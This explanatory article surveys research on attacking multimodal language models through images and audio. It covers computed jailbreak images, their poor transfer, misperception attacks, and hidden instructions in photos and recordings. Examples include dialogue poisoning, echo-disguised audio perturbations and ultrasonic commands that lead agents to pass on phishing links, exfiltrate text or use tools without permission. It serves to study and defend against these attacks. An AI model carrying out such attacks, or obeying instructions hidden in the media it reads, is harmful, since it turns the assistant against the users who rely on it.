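# How image and audio inputs widen the attack surface of language models

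## How images and sound reach a language model, and what an attacker can change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then, in safety training, teach it to refuse certain requests. The best-known models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now also take inputs such as photographs, screenshots, recordings and video. Each type of input is called a modality. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, while an audio-language model takes sound without first transcribing it.

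In 2023, two groups of researchers attacked such models through the new inputs. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues computed images that bypassed models' safety training. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues hid a third party's instructions in images and recordings. Qi and colleagues wrote that adding vision expands the attack surface, an idea now common in the field. Whether it holds for every added modality depends on what "attack surface" means and on what happens to an image or sound between the upload and the answer.

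### Attack surface

The term *attack surface* comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For a language model, it is useful to define the term slightly more narrowly, as all the points where an attacker can feed input to the system or otherwise influence it.

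In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) propose a way to measure a program's attack surface. They list the routines through which data enters or leaves the program, the channels that an attacker can connect to, and the stored data that an attacker can tamper with. They argue that simply counting these items is misleading, because a flaw in a routine with administrator rights is far more useful to an attacker than one in a routine without them. So they weight each item by the damage it allows divided by the effort needed to reach it. A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage, but they warn that it does not imply many flaws.

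A text-only chat assistant has one obvious entry point, and a button for uploading photographs adds another. If the assistant also opens web pages and looks at the pictures on them, a stranger can tamper with any of those pictures without access to the chat. The damage depends on what else the assistant can do, so a hijacked model that can send email is worse than one that can only talk. A new modality enlarges the attack surface by definition if we only count entry points, but it is an open question how much it adds once we account for the effort an attack takes and the damage it does.

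### From image to answer

Google's Gemma 3 is one example, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. An encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so 256 vectors represent the whole image. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) then gives each of them the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words.

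The joining step is almost disappointingly simple. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write it, for the models they attacked, as

answer = decoder( text vectors ‖ image vectors ),

where ‖ means putting one list after the other. From there the language model does what it does with any text. It passes the whole sequence through its layers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats.

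Models differ in how they pass images to the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small network merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the system also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Other developers have dropped the separate encoder. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to project raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model's vector space. The larger Gemma 4 models use an encoder with 550 million parameters instead.

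Such a model still encodes its inputs. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this Gemma model the same recordings with different accompanying text and pictures, and compared its internal vectors for the sound. The vectors hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, with a similarity well above 0.9. The early layers had learned to act as an encoder. The researchers did not test attacks, but their finding gives little reason to think that removing the separate encoder removes the stage at which a doctored picture takes effect.

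### From sound to answer

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model reads the transcript. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that this arrangement is slow and loses acoustic information such as tone. It does help security, because whatever an attacker does to the recording can reach the language model only as words, which a person or a filter can read first.

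Direct input removes that bottleneck. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical design. The system resamples the sound to 16,000 values a second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of pitch holds at each moment. An encoder compresses the spectrogram into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds. These vectors join the text and image vectors in a single sequence, so no transcript is needed.

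The vectors in that design are continuous, meaning their numbers can take any value, so a slightly different sound gives a slightly different vector. Other systems turn sound into discrete tokens by comparing each vector with a fixed list, called a codebook, and passing on only the index numbers of the best-matching entries, much as text arrives as entries from a fixed vocabulary. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Next* (2026) does this for images as well as audio. This rounding discards information. The same company's earlier *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes switching from discrete tokens to continuous features partway through training because the tokens lost fine acoustic detail. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) feeds the model discrete tokens and continuous features together.

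When sound is rounded to discrete tokens, a tiny change to the sound may disappear, or it may change a token to a different one. There is nothing in between, so an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since Chen and colleagues get around the problem by estimating the gradient from samples.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The language model receives all its input as one sequence of vectors. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) points out that the language model in Qwen 2.5 VL treats image vectors the same as text token vectors.

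The model in *GroundAnything* (2026) has special tokens for the start and end of an image, and chat formats begin each turn with a marker that shows whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The token sequence therefore shows which parts are images and who is speaking in each turn, but not what authority any part has. A photograph that a user uploads is part of the user's turn, whoever made it, and nothing marks a sentence in the photograph as written by someone else.

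Sound is harder to handle than images because a recording can be an instruction, as in a spoken chat, material to work on, as in a request to summarise a meeting, or both at once. Chen and colleagues describe a "blurred boundary between instruction and data". Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and user data along separate routes, so that the data can never run as a command. Language models have no separate route for data. Developers can train a model to disregard instructions that appear in images, and this may well help, but an attacker can try to overcome that learned tendency.

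### Why many small changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model misbehave. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the attacker as searching for a change δ to an input x, no larger than some budget ε, that brings the model's output on x + δ as close as possible to a chosen target. A common budget limits how much each pixel value can change but allows all of them to change.

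A toy model shows why that is a generous allowance. Suppose the model computes a single score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, 150,528 in all, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the attacker move every value by 16/255, about 6% of the scale, which is a limit that Qi and colleagues use. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones, so every change pushes the score the same way. If the average size of a weight is 0.001, the total shift is

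150,528 × 16/255 × 0.001 ≈ 9.4.

With 100 inputs instead of 150,528, the shift is about 0.006. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model complies with a request, a shift of 9.4 multiplies those odds by more than 12,000, while a shift of 0.006 raises them by less than 1%.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their quantity. If the same pixels moved by the same amount, but up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel. With every weight at 0.001, the typical shift would be around 0.02. Ordinary camera noise does not jailbreak models because its changes mostly cancel in this way.

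The example keeps the size of the weights fixed as the number of inputs grows, which may not hold in real networks. The shift equals the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes. If each weight shrank in proportion as inputs were added, that sum would stay the same, and the shift would be no larger for a large image than for a small one. The example therefore shows how invisible changes can have a large effect, but not whether more pixels always mean more danger. Real networks are also far from linear, so attackers compute the gradient, which gives the best direction to change each pixel at the current image, then take a small step and compute it again. Sound gives attackers similar room, since ten seconds at 16,000 values a second contain 160,000 numbers to adjust. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

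### Three attacks with one photograph

Take a photograph of a used car with a dented door, from a sales website.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce something its safety training makes it refuse. The user downloads a photograph, computes a perturbation, and uploads the altered image with a forbidden request. The photograph's subject doesn't matter. The attack succeeds if the model complies, and the harm falls on anyone the user then hurts with the answer.

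In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, someone selling a car might hide an instruction in a photograph of it before posting the photograph online. A buyer who doesn't know about the instruction then gives the photograph to an assistant and asks for advice about the car. The attack succeeds if the assistant does what the seller wanted, such as sending the buyer to a fraudulent payment page. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that even a model with no connection to the outside world is exposed, because the user supplies the image. Safety training may not help much either, because a recommendation to buy a car is not the sort of output that a model learns to refuse.

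A misperception attack makes the model describe an image or sound as something else. The seller is again the attacker and the buyer the victim, but the photograph contains no instruction. The attack succeeds if the assistant follows the buyer's request but misreads the photograph and reports that the door is undamaged. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples of injection, by contrast, the model could still answer questions about the image correctly while following the hidden instruction.

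Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Because the goals differ this much, readers can infer little about one kind of attack from the success rate of another, and even studies of the same kind of attack each define success differently. The evidence also covers some attacks and inputs more than others. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 21 concern safety training and 14 concern control of the model's behaviour, the category that includes injection. Of the same 65, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

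### Readable text, computed changes and access to the model

The seller can also use a cruder method and put a written note in the picture. This takes no mathematics, but the model must be able to read the note, which was a real limitation in 2023. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried adding plain text to images and spoken commands to audio, and neither worked on the two models they tested. Developers have since worked hard on teaching models to read text in images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists 30 million collected images of text and about 30 million synthetic ones in further languages in the model's training data. Better reading makes a model more useful, but it also exposes the model to written instructions that weaker models could not read. Written notes and computed perturbations call for different defences, since software that extracts text from images may catch a note, but a perturbation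 contains no text to extract.

These attacks also require different levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's answers, and can use them to test many variants and keep the ones that work best. If even the answers are hidden, the attacker must either write something a capable model will probably read or compute a perturbation on another model and rely on transfer, which means that an attack also works on a model it wasn't computed for. Jain and colleagues count 36 black-box works, 16 white-box, and 13 with partial or mixed access.

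The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is less clear in practice than in theory. Chen and colleagues point out that many providers publish their audio-language models or release models closely related to their commercial ones. Models from different developers can also have related image encoders. Gemma 3 uses an encoder called SigLIP, and Qwen3-VL's developers started from public checkpoints of its successor, SigLIP-2. An attacker who lacks a product's weights may still be able to download an encoder similar to the one it uses for images.

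## Images computed to defeat safety training, and whether they work on other models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed a white-box attack to compute a single image that would jailbreak a model whatever request came with it. An attacker could then reuse the image instead of computing a new one for each request.

### One image from 66 sentences

They started with 66 hateful sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then adjusted an image's pixels to make the model as likely as possible to produce those sentences. In symbols, they searched for the image x that minimises

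−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) − … − log p(y₆₆ | x),

where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to sentence yᵢ after seeing x. The formula contains no request. The attacker adds one later, next to the finished image.

The idea comes from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights. Developers adjust part of the input until the model does well on a few examples, and the model often handles new cases too. In this attack, the image is the part they adjust, and the task is writing harmful text.

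Besides hate speech, the image made the model produce disinformation and instructions for violent crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the image pushes the model into a general "jailbroken mode". The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not look inside the model to check it.

Most tests used MiniGPT-4, an open research model built on the chat model Vicuna. The researchers paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

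| Input alongside the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Computed image, values moved by up to 6% of the scale | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Computed image, no limit on the change | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Computed text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

With an ordinary picture (top row), MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence. The attack made a weakly protected model much worse, which is a smaller achievement than breaking one that reliably refuses. The last column also seems to rest on very little data. All its figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests three instructions with ten answers each.

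### The comparison with text

The bottom row comes from an attack through text. An image takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input sequence, so Qi and colleagues searched for 32 text tokens, which could be gibberish, to serve the same objective. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but the text it produced raised the probability of the 66 sentences less than even the most tightly limited image did. On violence and crime, the computed text left the model less compliant than an ordinary image did.

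This is the paper's main direct evidence that models are easier to attack through images than through text. The researchers note that they have no theoretical guarantee of this and that better search methods for text might narrow the gap. The result comes from comparing one text method, published in 2020, with one image method on one model.

### More toxic output on other models

An automated test covered two more models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. InstructBLIP is also built on Vicuna, but this version of LLaVA is built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had much stronger safety training. The test gave each model 1,225 openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and a classifier checked the outputs for six kinds of toxicity. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one kind.

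| Image computed on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

An image computed on LLaVA's own weights raised its toxic output from 9.2% to 52.3%, despite the model's stronger safety training. Images computed on the other models had far less effect on LLaVA. Transfer worked best between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a language model. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's typical effect, because each is the best result from four versions of the image.

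An attacker who can't access a product's weights needs more than this. Getting a model to continue a nasty sentence in a nasty way is much easier than getting it to give a useful answer to a forbidden question.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, applied a stricter standard for success. They computed images to draw out answers that were both harmful and useful to the person asking, and had Claude 3 Opus score the results. They tested more than 40 open models with various encoders, language models and training data.

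White-box attacks worked every time, and safety training in the underlying language model made no visible difference to how long they took. But an image computed on one model had almost no effect on any other, even when the two shared an encoder or a language model. The researchers then computed images against eight models at once, a standard way to encourage transfer. Each image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

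The experiments found transfer only between nearly identical models. One experiment took models that began with the same encoder, language model and connector (the small network that joins the two), and trained some of them on additional data. An image computed on the original raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Training a model for longer also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the model scored about 40% under attack, compared with about 30% without it. The image did not transfer at all to another model that started from the same parts but whose connector was trained alone before the language model was trained.

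Images computed against eight near-identical models at once transferred well to most of the close relatives left out of the attack, but never to the one with the separately trained connector. Few attackers will have eight close relatives of a commercial model. The result is more worrying for a company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps its own version private.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. They read the 2023 experiments as showing more toxic output from other models but not full jailbreaks, so their result is compatible with the toxicity table.

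They also suggest a reason for the failures. Qi and colleagues calculate that a small colour image can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations. With so many possible images, the search may easily find one that exploits a quirk of the model under attack and has no effect on others. That would explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one. If this is right, images transfer poorly for the same reason they are so effective in white-box attacks, which is that the search has so many to choose from.

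### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on its internal representation of that data. Attacks on data can transfer because similar models respond to the same data in similar ways. But each model has its own internal representation, so a change computed for one model's representation has little effect on another model.

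They prove this for a very simple network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies them by weights w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network stores the same information differently, with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x does the same harm to both.

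Now add a change δ to the representation instead. The first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. The most harmful δ of a given length points in the direction of w. If Q is a random rotation, the second network suffers a share of the harm equal to the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this share is usually tiny. Its average absolute size is approximately

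√(2 / (πH)).

At 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a 7-billion-parameter language model, this gives √(2 / (3.14 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012. On average, about 1.2% of the harm carries over to the rotated copy in absolute size, and half the time the shift is in the wrong direction for the attacker. This average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times the dimensions halve it. A heading in the paper says the harm falls "exponentially", but that is true only of the chance that a large share carries over. At 4,096 dimensions, the paper's bound puts the chance of even 10% carrying over below three in a billion.

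### Is an image an attack on the representation?

The difficulty is that an image is itself data. Every model receives the same pixels the attacker changed, and the proof shows that such changes transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function. In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments with image classifiers, changes to pixels transferred well, while changes to internal layers mostly did not.

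To apply their account to vision-language models, the researchers have to assume that text is the model's real data and that an image acts like a disturbance of its internal state. They acknowledge that this assumption is implicit in their thinking, and their proof does not establish it.

Some of their experiments do support it. They found that different models' connectors turned the same pictures into very different vectors. When they skipped the encoder and connector and computed the attack directly on the vectors entering the language model, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the connector is the obstacle, which is consistent with the failure to transfer to the model with the separately trained connector. No ordinary user could carry out the vector attack, because it requires writing vectors directly into the model. Computed *text* did transfer between the same kind of vision-language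 models, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

The explanation probably applies more narrowly than the slogan suggests. Two models can respond similarly to ordinary photographs but quite differently to a strange pattern of pixels, because their connectors map it to different representations. The models do not compute the same function on such patterns, so an attack that works on one is no longer guaranteed to work on the other. The experiments covered only models with a separate connector, so they do not establish why Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between models without one.

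### Jailbreaks in 2026

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) describes an attack that makes harmful answers more likely, as the 2023 attack did, and also reduces the model's attention to the start of the conversation, where system instructions and role markers sit. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. On the open model Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded on 94.4% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 68.8% for the older method. The paper also reports partial transfer to closed models.

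The researchers then tried images computed on Qwen-VL against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's main text reports success rates of 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8%, but a table in the appendix gives averages of 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The lower figures agree with the separate results in the table, so they are safer to use. The older method averaged between 5.9% and 11.6%. The table has no figures for unaltered images, so it is hard to say how much of this success the perturbation caused. All three closed models are also now old.

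The images also lost most of their effect after minor processing. On Qwen-VL, saving them as high-quality JPEG files cut success from 92% to 6%, and shrinking them by a tenth and enlarging them again cut it to 10%. Low levels of random noise made almost no difference. A perturbation that depends on such fine detail may not survive the processing a product applies to uploads.

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with a collection of 47,524 ready-made attacks, computed or written with the help of open models. Only one of its five methods uses a computed perturbation, and that method always adds a text prompt reworked to disguise the request. On 1,100 examples, this combination succeeded 7.9% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 43.6% on Claude Opus 4.7, 38.7% on Claude Opus 4.8, 15.9% on GPT-5.4, 49.1% on GPT-5.5 and 38.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions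 were not reliably more resistant.

The reworked text may account for most of these results, so they don't prove that image jailbreaks now transfer. Measuring the image's contribution would require running the same prompts with an unaltered picture. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. An automated classifier judged the answers, and Gallivanone and colleagues note that modern models rarely comply outright and more often mix harmful material into long, otherwise harmless replies.

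Attacks that put text in the image often did better than the computed images. The most consistent of them worked on all six closed models, at rates from 66.2% to 83.2%. An attacker who wants to jailbreak a closed model through images therefore has little reason to use gradients to compute one.

### Making closed models misperceive an image

Computed images do appear to transfer to other models when the attacker only wants a model to misdescribe an image. In recent misperception attacks, the attacker starts with two pictures and alters the first until several open encoders give it nearly the same features as the second, while it still looks like the first picture to a person. In the used-car example, people would still see the dent, but the picture's features would resemble those of an undamaged car.

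In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match each picture both as a whole and by groups of small patches within it. They use five open models as stand-ins for the target and repeatedly vary brightness and colour while computing each image, so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of any one encoder. They tested the images on closed models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report better transfer than earlier attacks.

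Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* by focusing on fine detail in the encoders' features and smoothing the gradients. Across 1,000 image pairs, their method beat the strongest earlier one by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Yuan and colleagues' test defines success fairly generously. The target model describes both the altered picture and the one it imitates, GPT-4o rates how similar the descriptions are, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success. If five attempts scored 0.3, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the success rate would be 80% at that threshold, 40% at 0.65 and 20% at 0.8. The researchers also report a second measure at three levels of strictness, which helps with this problem. Even so, a general similarity score may miss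 the detail that matters to a victim. For example, two descriptions of a silver hatchback could be very similar even if only one mentions a dent.

### Why misperception may transfer better

The most likely explanation is that the attack changes features that the models share because they all need to represent what a picture shows. Developers train encoders on similar material so that they can tell a dog from a bicycle, and a connector that failed to pass this information on would be useless. A perturbation that moves a picture's features towards "dog" in five encoders therefore has a good chance of doing so in a sixth.

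No such pressure leads different models to stop refusing in response to the same meaningless pattern. Whether a pattern works depends on where a model's connector maps it and how the language model reacts. Unlike a misperception attack, a jailbreak also has to overcome safety training.

This also limits the claim that images act like changes specific to one model's internal state. If that were true of every image attack, attacks that make a model misperceive an image should also fail to transfer to other models.

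However, part of the gap may come from the effort researchers have put into each problem. The recent misperception attacks combine several encoders with techniques designed for transfer, while Schaeffer and colleagues used a plainer method for their jailbreaks. Computing both kinds of image with the same techniques and testing them on the same closed models would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker's goal.

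## Instructions hidden in images and sounds

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described indirect prompt injections that the victim unwittingly delivers to the model. The attacker puts an altered photograph in a marketing email or a job application, or sends an altered voice message, and waits for the recipient to ask a chatbot about it. Earlier injection attacks relied on models that read web pages or emails themselves, but this one can reach a model without internet access because the user supplies the image or recording.

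### Forcing an answer and planting an instruction

The first attack makes the model give an answer that the attacker wrote, such as a message sending the user to a fraudulent website. The attacker chooses the answer y* and looks for the change δ to an image or recording x that minimises

−log p(y* | q, x + δ),

where q is the user's question. This is close to the formula that Qi and colleagues used for jailbreaks, with one chosen answer in place of 66 hateful sentences. The attacker can't see q, so the researchers computed the change using questions that a user would plausibly ask, such as a request to describe the picture.

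The second attack, which they call dialogue poisoning, uses a forced answer to plant an instruction. A chatbot keeps track of a conversation by receiving all the earlier turns again with each new question. If the attacker forces the first answer to contain an instruction w, then the model's input at the second question is

q₁ ‖ image ‖ w ‖ q₂.

The instruction is now ordinary text in the model's input and stays there as long as the software keeps the first answer in the history, so the image only has to work once. In one example, the model LLaVA kept talking like a pirate while it discussed the picture with the user.

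The researchers could have put a marker in the forced answer to make the instruction look like the user's own words, but a chatbot's software might have filtered the marker out. Instead, they had the model output the instruction as a rule it would follow from then on.

### Why two simpler methods failed

Adding written text or spoken commands had failed on the team's two models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2023 paper, attributes the failure of written text to the models' poor reading ability. LLaVA and two similar models could not recognise even black words on a white background.

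The team also tried to alter an image until its vectors matched those of a written instruction:

encoder(x + δ) ≈ text vectors of w.

Matching a picture's vectors to those of a written instruction would have made the language model process the picture as if it were the instruction. The attempt failed because of the modality gap. The image encoder and the text vectors come from different models that were not trained to produce matching vectors, so no picture produces vectors close enough to those of the text. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses each picture or recording into a single vector, the size of one text token, which leaves little room for a sentence. Even a perfect match would have erased the picture's content and left the model unable to answer the user's question.

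Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, avoided the gap by imitating an instruction's effect instead of its vectors. They recorded LLaVA's responses to many ordinary requests when the prompt also contained the instruction. Then they searched for an image that produced the same responses without the instruction.

### From examples to success rates

Bagdasaryan and colleagues fairly described their results as "initial proofs of concept". They tested two open models of 7 billion parameters each and published sample conversations without success rates. They had white-box access and set no limit on how much they changed the image or sound. In dialogue poisoning, the planted instruction also appears in the model's first reply, where the user can read it.

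Other researchers soon dealt with most of these problems. Bailey and colleagues made small changes to images and tested them with user requests they had not used to compute those images. They reported success rates above 80% for four kinds of attack on a larger version of LLaVA. One attack made the model write a command that would email the user's private text to the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues removed the first reply that gave the attack away. They computed each image from example answers that addressed the user's question properly but also included the attacker's slant or advertisement. On three open models, these images got spam into 33% to 51% of answers, compared with 1% to 36% for typing the same instruction into the prompt. The images were less reliable at changing the tone of an answer, and they barely affected GPT-4o, a closed model. The attack still required white-box access,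 and as with jailbreaks, computed images seldom transfer to other models.

### Attacks disguised as echoes

The 2023 experiments included only a few audio examples. The first large test came in 2026, when Chen and colleagues used a method called AudioHijack on 13 audio-language models. They computed changes to 15-second clips using 100 user requests, then tested the altered clips on the models with 100 different requests. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways, including refusing to help, passing on a phishing link and using tools without permission.

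Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, with both extremes coming from the tests of tool use, which covered only three models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, tested on all 13 models, average success was between 84% and 94%. The exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. It rounds sound to a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, so the attacker has few options. Two other models that use discrete tokens have vocabularies of more than 16,000, and the rounding gave them little protection.

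The user's request can draw the model's attention away from a recording, so the researchers computed each clip against many requests at once and rewarded changes that increased attention to the audio. Clips computed against a single request succeeded only 18% to 65% of the time on new requests, while those computed against many succeeded more than 77% of the time. When the altered 15 seconds were part of a ten-minute recording, success on one small model fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

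To hide the changes, the researchers made them sound like reverberation. An echoing room adds delayed copies of a sound to the original, which we can write as

y(t) = k₀x(t) + k₁x(t − 1) + k₂x(t − 2) + …,

where x is the original sound and the numbers k describe the room. AudioHijack starts from the echo of a real room and adjusts these numbers until the model misbehaves. The result resembles a recording from a slightly different room, whereas adding a perturbation directly tends to produce electronic noise. On a standard measure of speech quality that runs to about 4.5, the echo method scored 3.16 and the better of two direct methods 2.23.

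The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but they measured this with software rather than human listeners. They also compared the altered clips with versions of the originals that already had a natural echo. The scores suggest that a listener would take the clip for an ordinary recording, but someone who knew the original might well notice the difference.

### Public weights as a route into commercial products

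AudioHijack requires a model's weights, but it can still work against some commercial services because Microsoft and Mistral AI publish the weights of some of the models they sell access to. An attacker can download such a model, compute as many recordings as they like, and discard the failures. The service's operator can't observe any of this and receives only the finished recording.

Chen and colleagues tested this on three commercial voice agents, using recordings that had already worked on the public models. Against the two agents with a close public counterpart, success ranged from 52% to 98% depending on the misbehaviour. Unauthorised tool use succeeded 58% of the time on one and 65% on the other. The third agent had the same audio encoder as a public model but a different, much larger language model. Success against it ranged from 14% for phishing links, which must be exact, to 65%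 for refusals.

The first two results are consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks transfer between nearly identical models. The third is more surprising, because in their experiments a shared encoder was not enough for jailbreaks to transfer. Audio jailbreaks may transfer a little more easily, although one pair of models is weak evidence. The researchers say that transfer between model families remains poor, so a company that publishes no model similar to its product is much less exposed to this attack.

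Simple defences did little. Warning the model about injected instructions usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points, and asking the model to check its own answers caught 28% of attacks. A detector that examined the model's attention caught 93%. When the researchers changed the attack to draw less of the model's attention, the detector caught only 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

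### Commands played over the user's speech

An attacker in the same room needs neither the model's weights nor a file that the user will upload. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that an attacker plays while the user is talking to a voice agent. It tests ten ways to keep the user from noticing or understanding the commands. Some use sound above the range of human hearing, some distort the speech until it resembles noise, and some put the command in a foreign language.

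They tested 11 agents in a sandbox with simulated tools, and another language model helped judge whose instructions the agents had followed. The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average and 69.1% against Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable. Success also depended heavily on the method. Across all the agents, whispered commands worked 5.8% of the time and ultrasonic ones 81.6%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 27.0%, but this doesn't make it the safest design. Without any attack, it completed only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent that often fails to carry out its owner's commands will also fail to carry out some of an attacker's. The attacks also reduced the average share of users' requests that the agents completed from 76% to 25%. This is a drawback for the attacker, because a user whose request goes unanswered may suspect that something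 is wrong.

The team also tried the attacks on a commercial smartphone with 20 volunteers. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time and the volunteers rarely noticed them, but producing them required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker.

Liu and colleagues also built a detector that separates the overlapping sounds, checks whether the second voice belongs to someone other than the user, and transcribes it to see whether it contains a meaningful command. Its accuracy reached 96% for some attacks, but ultrasonic commands still succeeded 34% of the time with the detector running.

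False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The detector wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. It looks for a second person saying something meaningful, so it can mistake a colleague for an attacker. It may also miss an attacker who plays back a recording or a clone of the user's own voice.

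### Written instructions begin to work

These spoken commands resemble one of the methods that failed in 2023, and written instructions in images have also gone from failing to sometimes working. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, added a written instruction above each of 500 pictures to drop the user's task and do another. The attack worked 15.8% of the time on GPT-4V and 6.6% on Gemini, but only 0.6% on LLaVA-1.5. Across five models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.861 with accuracy at reading text in images.

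Five models are very few for a correlation, and the models that read text better were also better at following instructions in general. Still, the result fits what happened in 2023, when written text failed on models that were worse at reading it.

Later results depend heavily on what else the model has to do. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) blended faint text into photographs, and their attack succeeded up to 64% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. But they sent each photograph without any user request, so the hidden instruction had nothing to compete with, and the attack only had to produce a short fixed reply.

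### Adaptive text against computed images

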